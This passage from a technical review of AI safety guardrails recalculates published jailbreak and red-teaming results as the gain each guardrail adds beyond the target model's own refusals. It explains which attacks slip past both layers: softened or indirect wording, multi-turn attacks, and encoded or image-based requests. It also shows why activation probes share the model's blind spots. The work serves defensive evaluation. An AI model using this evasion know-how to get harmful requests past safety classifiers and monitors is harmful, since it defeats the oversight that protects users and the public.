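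These figures use phrase matching, so "answered" means the system didn't refuse. One of the authors read a random sample of 40 baseline answers and found 34 harmful. At that rate, about 448 of the 527 would be harmful. Even if all 17 leaks were harmful, the gain would be about 96%, so the labelling problem changes the model's attack success rate far more than it changes the gain.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored one response per prompt and ran the output guardrail on every response that wasn't a refusal, including responses to prompts that the input guardrail would have blocked. This let them work out the result for any combination of thresholds without running the model again. Anyone testing two layers should do the same, because if the output guardrail runs only on what the input guardrail lets through, the test can't show what it would have caught alone.

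### Who produced the refusals

The study by Zhang and colleagues shows how easily a tester can credit a guardrail with refusals that came from the model, or with an ability it wouldn't have in deployment. Besides the two encoded-attack conditions described earlier, they tested WildGuard in a third, where the request arrived as an image. They kept the same guardrail, target models (InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B) and judge, and used 100 harmful prompts per condition from HarmBench, a standard test set. The main difference between conditions was WildGuard's input.

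| What WildGuard read | Blocks by WildGuard | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 or 91, depending on the model | 0% |
| The encoded attack, as sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

A block replaces the model's response with a fixed message, so no response can be both a block and a refusal by the model. The researchers could therefore count the fixed messages and have a judge look for refusals in the rest. The count has to use exact matching, since a search for similar wording would also pick up the model's own refusals. This works on stored responses and costs almost nothing.

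Counting the refusals each layer produces can distinguish systems with similar overall refusal rates. When requests were in images and InternVL3-8B was the target, a system with a guardrail that reads images refused all 100 requests, and one with a text-only guardrail refused 91. The image-reading guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its system, while the text-only guardrail produced none of the 91.

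Zhang and colleagues planned this analysis after collecting their first data, which is normally a reason for caution. They then registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new conditions, and both held. A repeat of the encoded attacks gave almost the same block counts. The 41% to 45% range still comes from one guardrail, two models and a few attacks, so there is no reason to expect the same range elsewhere.

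The first two conditions in the table could occur in a deployed system, but the last could not. It results from a mistake that is easy to make even without the single-field code described earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that one widely used benchmark stores the plain request and the attacker's text in neighbouring fields without marking which is which. They found no published result that this mistake had inflated, and their only example comes from their own measurements.

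ECSO, the defence that re-checks the model's answer, cut the success rate of one encoded attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 68% to 5%, a benefit of 63 points. But ECSO had received the plain request. When it received the attacker's text instead, the benefit was 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A later run that collected both versions together found a benefit of 11 points with the attacker's text, again not significant. Access to the plain request added 18 to 60 points to ECSO's benefit in six of the seven combinations of model and attack. In the seventh, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it made little difference.

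A tester can catch this mistake by saving the exact text each guardrail received and comparing it with what the attacker sent. Before their image test, Zhang and colleagues checked that the 100 requests contained 100 images and only one distinct text, the placeholder.

Even with the right text, a guardrail's share of refusals can overstate its gain, because the share includes requests the model would have refused anyway. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 plainly worded requests in front of both InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. With InternVL3-8B, it produced 84% of the refusals, and attack success was 5% with or without it. With Pixtral-12B, it produced 89% of the refusals, and attack success fell from 45% to 9%. The shares differ by only five points, but the relative reduction in attack success was 0% for InternVL3-8B and 80% for Pixtral-12B. Explaining this difference requires matched runs without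 the guardrail, which show that InternVL3-8B would have refused nearly everything on its own.

### How many requests the test needs

The precision of the gain depends on the number of answered requests, A, and not directly on the size of the test set. For a guardrail that only blocks, the approximate 95% interval is

gain ± 1.96 × √( gain × (1 − gain) / A )

When Karne's test used the original wording, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 60 of 647 requests. With only 60 answered requests, a gain of 40% has an interval of about 12 points either way, from 28% to 52%. Anyone who repeats the test on that wording therefore can't reliably distinguish a gain of 35% from one of 45%, even with 647 requests in the test set.

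The interval is widest at a gain of 50%, so 50% is the safe value to plan with. The last three columns below show how many harmful requests the test needs when the model answers 50%, 9.3% or 1% of them.

| Interval at a gain of 50% | Answered requests | Model answers 50% | Model answers 9.3% | Model answers 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 192 | about 1,030 | 9,600 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 768 | about 4,100 | 38,400 |
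| ±3 points | 1,067 | 2,134 | about 11,500 | 106,700 |

At eight responses per request, 4,100 requests mean generating and judging about 33,000 responses. Testing on a more permissive model would cost less, but it would measure the guardrail's gain on the requests that model answers. Sampling more responses per request makes the labels more reliable and, under the eight-response rule, may add some answered requests. It doesn't remove the need for many requests, because eight responses to one request are not eight independent tests of the guardrail. For the same reason, Karne calculated intervals by resampling whole requests.

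The simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a guardrail blocks all 60 requests that the model answered, the formula gives an interval of zero width. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which Zhang and colleagues use for their reported proportions, runs from 94% to 100%. Neither interval accounts for errors by the judge or for attacks that the test set doesn't contain.

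A tester who runs two guardrails on the same answered requests should compare their verdicts request by request. Suppose one blocks 24 of 60 requests and the other blocks 33. The gains are 40% and 55%, and their separate confidence intervals overlap. If the better guardrail catches everything the other does plus nine more, McNemar's test, which uses only the requests on which the two disagree, gives a p-value of 0.004. If instead the better guardrail catches 14 that the other misses, and the other catches 5 that it misses, the gains are the same but the p-value is 0.06. The tester therefore needs to keep each guardrail's verdict on every request as well as the totals.

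## Published guardrail results recalculated as gain

Few published evaluations report relative defence gain, but some give enough figures to calculate it. The survey by Wang and colleagues is the most useful, because it reports both how often attacks got past each guardrail and how often they succeeded. It also suggests that a guardrail may overlap with the target model's own safety training. The two target models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B, are small open models from 2024 and 2023, so their attack success rates are out of date. Comparing the two models is still useful, because Llama-3 resisted far more of the attacks than Vicuna did.

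The researchers ran nine guardrails, some in several versions, against nine sets of attacks. The largest set held 1,000 "in-the-wild" jailbreak prompts, which people had written and shared. Other sets used machine-optimised suffixes (GCG), requests split into innocent-looking pieces (DrAttack), questions in Bengali (MultiJail), and conversations that move towards a harmful goal over several turns (ActorAttack and X-Teaming). GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

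### Average results on Llama-3

The table gives results for four guardrails that read the request. Without a guardrail, Llama-3 had an average attack success rate of 23.7% across the nine sets. Wang and colleagues report pass rates and attack success rates. The block rates are 100% minus the pass rates, and the gains are calculated by applying the formula to the average attack success rates.

| Input guardrail | Block rate | Attack success rate | Relative gain |
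|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 29.6% | 22.7% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard | 40.3% | 16.3% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 64.8% | 14.3% | 40% |
| GuardReasoner | 72.0% | 13.5% | 43% |

The original Llama Guard, built on Llama 2, blocked almost 30% of the attacks but lowered attack success by only one percentage point. GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving a verdict, had the largest gain, but that gain was still far below its block rate. Ranking the guardrails by block rate would have put GradientCuff, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in the target model's gradients, above GuardReasoner. GradientCuff blocked slightly more attacks, at 73.1%, but its gain was only 38%.

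The guardrails had different false positive rates, so the table doesn't show which is best. The input version of WildGuard flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, and one version of another guardrail, SelfDefend, flagged 22%.

X-Teaming also has a large effect on these averages. It succeeded against the bare model 91% of the time, and because every attack set has equal weight, it accounts for 43% of the average attack success. Most guardrails barely reduced that 91% rate. A guardrail that stopped every other attack but no X-Teaming attacks would have a gain of only 57%.

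### Attacks that changed between runs

The attacks X-Teaming, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer adapt their prompts to the system they attack, so a difference in attack success between systems could come from the prompts.

The results for the perplexity filter show how large this problem can be. The filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as a string of random characters. It let through every TAP prompt sent to Vicuna, so it can't have affected the outcome. Yet TAP succeeded 53% of the time without the filter and 83% with it, so the formula gives a gain of −57% when the true gain was zero.

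SmoothLLM's average also calls for caution. This defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each, and takes a vote over the model's responses. It appears to raise average attack success on Llama-3 from 23.7% to 30.3%, but the whole increase comes from ActorAttack, where the rate rises from 22.7% to 89.3%. Across the other eight sets, attack success falls slightly.

Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's character changes mainly help against adversarial suffixes. That could explain why it does little against ActorAttack, but it hardly explains why attack success nearly quadruples. SmoothLLM's pass rate and attack success rate on ActorAttack are both 89.3%, so every attack that passed counted as a success. On the in-the-wild prompts, 26.1% passed but only 11.5% succeeded. The ActorAttack result may therefore reflect how the researchers scored or recorded it,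 so it is weak evidence that SmoothLLM makes a model less safe.

### The six fixed attack sets

The other six sets are better for calculating gain because each target model received the same prompts with every guardrail. The responses seem to have stayed the same too, since attack success matched the bare model's to three decimal places wherever the perplexity filter passed a whole set. The gain should therefore equal the guardrail's block rate on answered requests. The averages below again weight the six sets equally.

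| Input guardrail | Llama-3 block rate | Llama-3 gain | Vicuna block rate | Vicuna gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 30% | 9% | 25% | 35% |
| Prompt Guard | 43% | 35% | 44% | 54% |
| WildGuard | 65% | 50% | 65% | 79% |
| GuardReasoner | 76% | 58% | 77% | 89% |

All four guardrails had a gain below their block rate on Llama-3 and above it on Vicuna. Their block rates were nearly the same on both models, so a benchmark of the guardrails alone would not have shown the difference.

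Vicuna answered 55% of the attacks in these sets, compared with 10% for Llama-3. A higher attack success rate limits how far the gain can fall below the block rate, but it can't explain why Vicuna's gains exceed the block rates.

Three of the six sets contain attacks that the researchers tailored to each model, which complicates the comparison. But both models received the same 1,000 in-the-wild prompts, and Llama Guard blocked 437 of them in both cases. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and rounded.

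| Target model | Requests answered | Llama Guard blocked, among answered | Llama Guard blocked, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78 | 16 (21%) | 421 of 922 (46%) |
| Vicuna-13B | 474 | 280 (59%) | 157 of 526 (30%) |

The same guardrail, tested on the same prompts, was weakest on the requests where it was needed with Llama-3 and strongest on those requests with Vicuna. The overlap therefore depends on the combination of guardrail and target model.

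"The rest" in this table includes more than refusals. A response that scored 4 for harm did not count as a successful attack, so some of the 421 blocks may have stopped partly harmful answers. Counting those answers would change the gain, but we can't calculate by how much from the published rates.

### Weakness by type of attack

A guardrail's average gain can be low because it is weak against the same types of attack as the model, or because it misses the same individual requests within each type. One can roughly separate these causes by calculating what the gain would be if the guardrail and the model missed requests independently within each fixed set.

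For GuardReasoner on Llama-3, this calculation gives a gain of 63%, compared with an average block rate of 76% and an actual gain of 58%. The type of attack therefore accounts for 13 of the 18 percentage points between the block rate and the actual gain. GuardReasoner blocked only 26% of ActorAttack, the fixed set that most often succeeded against Llama-3.

Llama Guard, by contrast, falls short mostly because it misses the same requests as Llama-3 within a set. Its block rate was 30%, and independence within each set would give a gain of 25%, but the actual gain was 9%. GradSafe, a guardrail that reads the model's gradients, had an even larger problem on the in-the-wild prompts. It blocked 40% of them but only about one of the 78 that Llama-3 answered.

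Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, blocked almost all or almost none of the prompts for several types of attack. It blocked every in-the-wild prompt and passed every Bengali prompt. On Llama-3 its gain was 35%, close to what it would be if the guardrail's blocks were independent of the model's refusals within each set of prompts. An operator could predict much of Prompt Guard's effect from the mix of attacks alone, which is not true of Llama Guard.

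ActorAttack is the main exception to the pattern on Llama-3. GuardReasoner blocked only 26% of the attacks but cut the attack success rate from 22.7% to 14.3%, a gain of 37%. WildGuard blocked 24%, with a gain of 34%. Both guardrails blocked a larger share of the attacks that Llama-3 answered than of the whole set.

That reading assumes both rates count the same thing. An ActorAttack conversation has several turns, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether the rates count turns or whole conversations. If the pass rate counted turns and attack success counted conversations, blocking one turn could stop an entire attack. The gain could then exceed the block rate even if the guardrail were no better on the requests the model answers than on the ones it refuses.

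Most of the other sets are too small to support firm conclusions on their own. GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack have 100 prompts each, and Llama-3 answered 13, 2 and 10 of them, respectively. GuardReasoner blocked 64 of the DrAttack prompts but only two of the ten that Llama-3 answered. The two layers appear to overlap, although the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 6% to 51%.

### Where the overlap explanation came from

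The output version of GuardReasoner had the lowest average pass rate on Llama-3, 14.1%, but its attack success rate was slightly higher than the input version's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the guardrail may have contributed less because it overlapped with the model's own safety mechanisms. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it separately.

The explanation relies on comparing the output version's 14.1% pass rate with the input version's 28.0%, but the two rates measure different things. An input guardrail's pass rate counts every attack it lets through, including those the model then refuses. An output guardrail's pass rate counts only the attacks that end in a harmful response it fails to catch, so it equals the attack success rate.

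The two versions have nearly the same attack success rate, at 14.1% and 13.5%, and which one is ahead depends on the attacks that changed between runs. On the six fixed sets, the output version had a gain of 63%, compared with 58% for the input version. So the result that prompted the suggestion of overlap has no shortfall for overlap to explain. The gap between block rate and gain for the input guardrails is better evidence of overlap.

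The mixed pass rates also affect the survey's overall ranking, which averages scores for attack success, pass rate, delay, memory use and false positives. The output version of Llama Guard ranks second of 13 despite a gain of only 5% on Llama-3, partly because its pass rate leaves out attacks the model refused. The input version of GuardReasoner has the highest gain but ranks last because it is slow and uses a lot of memory. Speed and memory matter to an operator, but the ranking is a poor guide to the harm each guardrail prevents.

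### Plain requests and defences that backfire

Llama Guard also had little effect in a test without jailbreaks. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six open models, using the unsafe questions in XSTest. GPT-4o-mini classified the responses, and the score was the share of questions that each system failed to reject.

| Target model | No defence | With Llama Guard | Relative gain |
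|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 20.1% | −11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 13.0% | −18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 6.0% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 25.5% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% | 27.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 14.0% | 7% |

Averaging the acceptance rates before calculating the gain gives about 5%, close to Llama Guard's results in Wang and colleagues' survey. Most of the changes are only one to four percentage points, and the test used only a few hundred questions, so the two negative gains are not good evidence of damage. New responses or inconsistent labels are more likely explanations, because Llama Guard only checked the model's output in this study.

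Self-Paraphrase, which rewords a request before the model answers it, is a more convincing case of a defence that backfires. It raised acceptance of unsafe questions on five of the six models. On Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance rose from 7.5% to 31.5%, a gain of −320%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that rewording often preserves the harmful intent. Preserving the intent would by itself leave acceptance unchanged, so the rewording probably also removes something that would have made the model refuse.

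The strongest defence in the study was Self-Defend, which checks the user's intent before the model answers. It cut acceptance on Mistral-7B from 28% to 1%, a gain of 96%. On Gemma-2-9B the gain was 100%, but Self-Defend also fully refused more than half of the safe questions in XSTest, which makes that gain much less attractive.

### Safety instructions on 2026 models

Among more recent models, a stronger target doesn't always mean a lower gain. *Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as agents that operate a phone through its screen. The user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as reading out another person's private data or skipping a security check. The agent saw a screenshot and replied, but the researchers did not carry out its actions.

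The "guardrail" in this study was a short safety instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. It can't block anything by itself. It is meant to make the target model refuse more often, so the results measure its effect on the model's own refusals, not what a separate guardrail would add. Two researchers reviewed every verdict by the automated judge.

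| Target model | Single requests, without → with | Gain | Four-turn conversations, without → with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% → 37.2% | 52% | 79.1% → 58.1% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% → 14.5% | 64% | 62.8% → 34.9% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% → 23.8% | 29% | 53.5% → 44.2% | 17% |

On single requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had fairly similar attack success rates without the instruction, but the gain was more than twice as large for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain for Qwen3.7-Plus, the weakest of the three, fell between the other two, so baseline attack success would not have predicted the order of the gains.

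The relative gain was lower on all three models when the user worked towards the goal over four turns instead of making a single request. With Claude Opus 4.8, the instruction reduced the attack success rate by about ten percentage points on single requests and nine in conversations. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the reductions were 26 and 28 points. The absolute gain changed little for these two models, and their relative gain fell because more attacks succeeded in conversations without the instruction. On Qwen3.7-Plus, the absolute gain also fell, from about 40 points to 21.

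The instruction also helped less when the user disguised the goal as a routine task. On Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was 39% for openly harmful requests and 18% for disguised ones. The other two models showed the same pattern with smaller differences. There were only 86 requests of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Guardrails that correct an agent's mistakes

A guardrail can also help an agent do an ordinary task correctly. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios, such as handling email, managing a calendar or looking up a customer's orders. Some scenarios included misleading tool results or hidden instructions. The guardrails checked each tool call for missing arguments, skipped steps and needless calls. If a call failed a check, the agent received feedback and could try again.

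This makes the guardrail's effect different from a block on a harmful request, but the same arithmetic works with task failure in place of attack success. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios without the guardrails. With them, it passed 30 of those and failed two it had passed without them, a net reduction of 28 failures, or 19%. Counting only the 30 recoveries would give 20%. The difference is small here, but a guardrail that changes the agent's behaviour can break tasks as well as fix them, so the calculation should include both.

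Naik and colleagues tested six target models, and the benefit did not shrink steadily as the models improved. The score rose by 7.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest in their main comparison, by 2.8 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and by about 5.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest. Failures fell by roughly a fifth for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and by about a tenth for GPT-5.2 Pro.

The size of these gains may depend on the evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered the guardrails, helped build the scenarios and judged the results. As a judge, it agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases, but it could still favour changes it had recommended as a guardrail.

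### The contrary case from Anthropic

Among guardrails with detailed published tests, Anthropic's input and output classifiers have the highest gains. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that asked for information about chemical weapons. Attack success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 86% without the classifiers and less than 5% with them, so the gain was at least 94%. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

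The choice of attacks favoured a high baseline attack success rate, because the researchers kept only prompts that had produced harmful answers from a helpful-only model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered most of those prompts, so few of the classifiers' blocks could duplicate its own refusals. The test shows that the classifiers stop attacks that get past built-in refusals, but it doesn't show how they would perform on a set where the model refuses nearly everything.

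A second test comes closer to that situation. The researchers randomly sampled prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier version of the system, then measured attack success as they added each layer in turn.

| System | Attack success rate | Gain over the safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | – |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% | – |
| Safety-trained model and input classifier | 2% | 86% |
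| Safety-trained model and both classifiers | 0.5% | 96% |

This is the strongest evidence that a guardrail can add a lot even when attack success is already low. The safety-trained model answered only 14% of the prompts, a lower share than Llama-3's average in Wang and colleagues' survey, but the classifiers still stopped nearly all of those attacks.

The helpful-only result helps explain the small overlap. That model also failed to give a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to about 84% of the prompts. The researchers think this was because attackers often changed the meaning of the question to get past the safeguards. Safety training lowered attack success by only two points, so built-in refusals did not cause most of the failures, and a low attack success rate alone does not show that the target model is good at refusing.

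The classifiers in this second test were prototypes set to block aggressively, and they refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A later version had lower attack success on the same prompts and wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic. But the attackers had not designed their prompts to beat that version, so its result may be too favourable.

Anthropic's classifiers also had a narrower scope than most of the guardrails in the survey. They covered dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trained them on many examples of attacks in that area. Their gain in that area is weak evidence of how well they would stop fraud or malware requests.

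The successor system described by Cunningham and colleagues refused only 0.05% of production traffic. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. The rate of discovery fell by 73%, but this is an improvement over older classifiers, not a gain over a model without classifiers.

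The count is also too small to measure the improvement precisely. At the previous rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, and finding one instead could be partly luck. The two systems also protected different Claude models. To calculate the successor's relative defence gain, Anthropic would need to report attack success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the classifiers off and on, using attacks of comparable strength.

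## Why guardrails and models miss the same requests

Guardrails and models may miss the same requests because they rely on the same cue. If both mainly catch requests that state a harmful aim openly, a request that only implies the aim will get past both. Karne tested this by rewording harmful requests without changing what they ask for, then running a model and seven guardrails on every version.

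### One request in three wordings

Karne kept 647 of 714 requests from three public test sets. Each request has three versions: an indirect one that implies the aim, a direct one that states it plainly, and a blunt one that states it with nothing softened. One version is the unchanged original, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. Of the originals, 335 were blunt, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect, so these test sets contain very little indirect wording.

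Two judge models checked that the versions asked for the same thing and that explicitness rose by at least two points on a ten-point scale from one version to the next. Two people who hadn't seen the labels then checked 100 sets of three versions. One thought the request stayed the same in 97% of the sets, and the other in all of them. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, where chance would give 17%. They mostly ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. So the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is well supported, but the one between direct and blunt is weaker.

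The rewriting also changed more than how explicit the requests were. Indirect versions could use a hypothetical, a fictional frame or an innocent pretext, and their median length was 46 tokens, compared with 20 for direct versions and 32 for blunt ones. Length alone can't explain the results below, because the direct versions are the shortest but their results fall between those of the other two. But the test can't separate the effect of a fictional frame from the effect of leaving out harmful words. The rewriter also refused to rewrite 29 requests, mostly biological ones, so the results may not apply to biological weapons.

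### How the model and the guardrails responded

With its reasoning mode off, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 60 of the 647 requests as originally worded, under Karne's eight-response rule. It answered 12 in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version.

The guardrails blocked fewer requests as the wording softened. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. The table gives the results for indirect wording, with every guardrail set to block 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The guardrails in the last three rows use the target model's activations. Latent Guard compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

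| Guardrail | AUROC | Blocked, all 647 | Blocked, 307 refused | Blocked, 340 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% | 66% | 24% |

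The relative defence gain on indirect requests (last column) is below the block rate for all seven guardrails, though only slightly for gpt-oss-safeguard. On direct requests, however, gpt-oss-safeguard blocked 78% of the refused requests and only 39% of the answered ones. Its figures are majority votes over three runs because its verdicts on 17% to 25% of requests changed between runs.

A test set that mixes the three wordings has a larger gap, because most of the requests the model answered are indirect and the guardrails are weakest on indirect wording. The next table, calculated from Karne's published rates, pools all 1,941 versions, of which the model answered 423. The middle column gives the gain each guardrail would have if its misses were independent of the model's within each wording.

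| Guardrail | Block rate | Gain if independent within each wording | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 62% | 28% | 11% |
| Qwen3Guard | 76% | 50% | 35% |
| WildGuard | 80% | 61% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 70% | 62% | 52% |

Wording explains 19 of the 28 points between WildGuard's block rate and its gain. It explains about two-thirds of the gap for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, but less than half for gpt-oss-safeguard. The rest comes from requests that the guardrail and the model both miss even when the wording is at the same level. Real traffic won't contain the three wordings in equal numbers, so these gains illustrate the effect but don't predict the gain in a deployed system.

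Karne repeated the test of the four text guardrails with Qwen3-32B as the target model, which answered even more of the indirect requests (482 of 647). Llama Guard 3 was 3.4 times as likely to block an indirect request that Qwen3-32B refused as one it answered, but gpt-oss-safeguard blocked the two groups about equally often. Both target models are open models with around 30 billion parameters, and all the requests were in English. Each request took a single turn, so the results don't cover attacks spread over a conversation, such as ActorAttack.

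### High AUROC with few useful blocks

The attention probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on indirect requests but blocks only 22% of those the model answers. A harmful request that scores higher than 90% of harmless prompts still counts towards a high AUROC, but a guardrail limited to a 1% false positive rate won't block it.

Suppose a guardrail scores 22% of harmful requests higher than nearly every harmless prompt, and scores each of the rest higher than 90% of harmless prompts. Its AUROC is about 0.92, but at a 1% false positive rate it blocks only 22% of the harmful requests. AUROC can also be high when the guardrail gives low scores to the harmful requests the model answers, if it gives high scores to those the model would refuse anyway.

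A looser threshold catches some of the missed requests. At a 10% false positive rate, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests that the model answered only when they were worded more softly, down from 177 at 1%. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272, down from 321. But few operators would accept blocking one ordinary prompt in ten.

The number of misses also depends on which harmless prompts set the threshold. When Karne set the 1% threshold on a different collection of chatbot prompts, Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330. More of those prompts got high scores, so the threshold had to be higher to keep false alarms at 1%.

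### How softer wording gets past both layers

According to Karne, the model and the guardrail both treat blunt wording as evidence of harm. Softening a request removes the words and statements of intent that mark it as harmful. In both systems, its activations then move closer to those of harmless requests. The model answers, and the guardrail's score drops below the threshold. Both layers miss the request for the same reason, even though neither affects the other.

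To test this, Karne measured a "harm reading" in the target model. The difference between the model's average activations on 100 harmful prompts and on 100 harmless ones gives a direction. A request's reading is how far its activations lie along that direction, measured in standard deviations (SDs) of the readings for 10,000 ordinary prompts. Karne built a similar reading inside Qwen3Guard.

| Harm reading | Indirect wording | Blunt wording |
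|---|---|---|
| In the target model, requests it refused | 3.1 SD | 4.9 SD |
| In the target model, requests it answered | 1.2 SD | 1.5 SD |
| In Qwen3Guard, requests the target refused | 2.9 SD | 4.4 SD |
| In Qwen3Guard, requests the target answered | 2.2 SD | 3.7 SD |

In both systems, readings are lower for the requests that the target model answered. But the groups contain different requests at each wording, which could explain part of the pattern. The 344 requests that the target model answered only in softer wording are better evidence, because we can compare two wordings of the same request. The reading fell by 3.8 SD in the target model and by 2.1 SD in Qwen3Guard from the blunt version to the softer one that the target model answered.

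The reading accounts for only part of what Qwen3Guard does. A guardrail that used only this reading would block 13% of the answered indirect requests, while Qwen3Guard blocks 26%. In Llama Guard 3, a similar reading nearly reproduces the guardrail's verdicts.

### The steering test

These readings are correlations, so Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly. Karne used half of the requests to compute an "explicitness direction", the average change in activations from a request's indirect version to its blunt version. Karne then took the indirect requests in the other half that the target model had answered and added this direction to their activations, without changing the text that Qwen3Guard received.

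The table shows the share of those requests that Qwen3Guard flagged. A push of 1 is the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions.

| Size of push | Explicitness direction | Same, with the harm direction removed | Direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

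A full push raised the share from 26% to 100%, while a random push of the same size had no effect, so the result isn't just a reaction to disturbed activations. In the most telling control, Karne rewrote 450 harmless prompts in the same three wordings and computed the direction from those alone. Pushing along that direction still brought the share to 96%.

The test shows that making Qwen3Guard's internal representation of a request blunter is enough to change its verdict, but not that Qwen3Guard relies mainly on bluntness in normal operation. The guardrail blocks only about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, even though these are often direct too, so bluntness probably affects the verdict in combination with the subject of the request. Karne also cautions that removing one harm direction may leave other information about harm in the activations.

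This was one intervention on one guardrail. The target model didn't get the same test, so the evidence that it responds to bluntness comes from the rewording and the harm readings.

The explanation might also account for Llama Guard's results in Wang and colleagues' survey, where it did badly on the requests that Llama-3 answered and well on those that Vicuna answered. A model with weak safety training will answer many blunt requests, which a guardrail catches easily. Without explicitness scores for the survey's prompts, this is only a guess.

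### Why activation probes inherit the blind spot

A probe has this problem too. It can use information inside the target model that never appears in the text, but the model's harm reading also falls when the wording softens. Latent Guard blocks requests with a reading above about 2.1 SD. Among indirect requests, the average reading is 3.1 SD for those the model refused and 1.2 SD for those it answered. The probe therefore tends to block requests the model already refuses and miss the ones it answers, which are the ones an operator needs it to catch.

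Karne's two probes were no better, blocking 67% and 71% of the refused indirect requests but only 21% and 22% of the answered ones. All three guardrails that use activations had a lower gain than every text guardrail except Llama Guard 3. Four more versions of the probes had the same problem.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 ways of using activations to detect harm on 15 open models. It took activations from the last token of the user's instruction and the last token before the model's reply. The second token is part of the fixed formatting around the conversation. By that point, the activations may already determine whether the model will refuse.

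They then looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. A score that reflects only the request can't show which model refused. They measured how strongly a score was linked to the model's own decision. On this scale, 0 means no link, and the model's own probability of starting with a refusal reaches 0.45. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply.

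Mishra and colleagues conclude that Karne's explanation fits the end of the instruction, where the probe and the model respond separately to the same wording. Just before the reply, the shared blind spot has a more direct cause, since the probe detects the model's decision to refuse. Such a probe can predict a refusal early and with little compute, but it can't serve as an independent check on the model.

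The activations at the end of the instruction were also less informative for reworded requests. Every activation method had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on requests like those in the training data, but Latent Guard's median on reworded requests was 0.65, even after training on 2,000 examples of each class. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the text scored 0.75 with the same training data.

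When applied just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful requests, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same false positive rate. However, Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by matching phrases. When they audited 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of Latent Guard's extra catches may therefore be redundant blocks on requests that the model refused in wording that the phrase matching missed, or answered only in a sanitised form.

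The same labels affect their finding that methods using this position caught refused requests 4.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne found lower ratios of about 3 for the two probes and Latent Guard, but these are more trustworthy because a judge model labelled the responses and human annotators checked a sample.

### Refusal wording in the response

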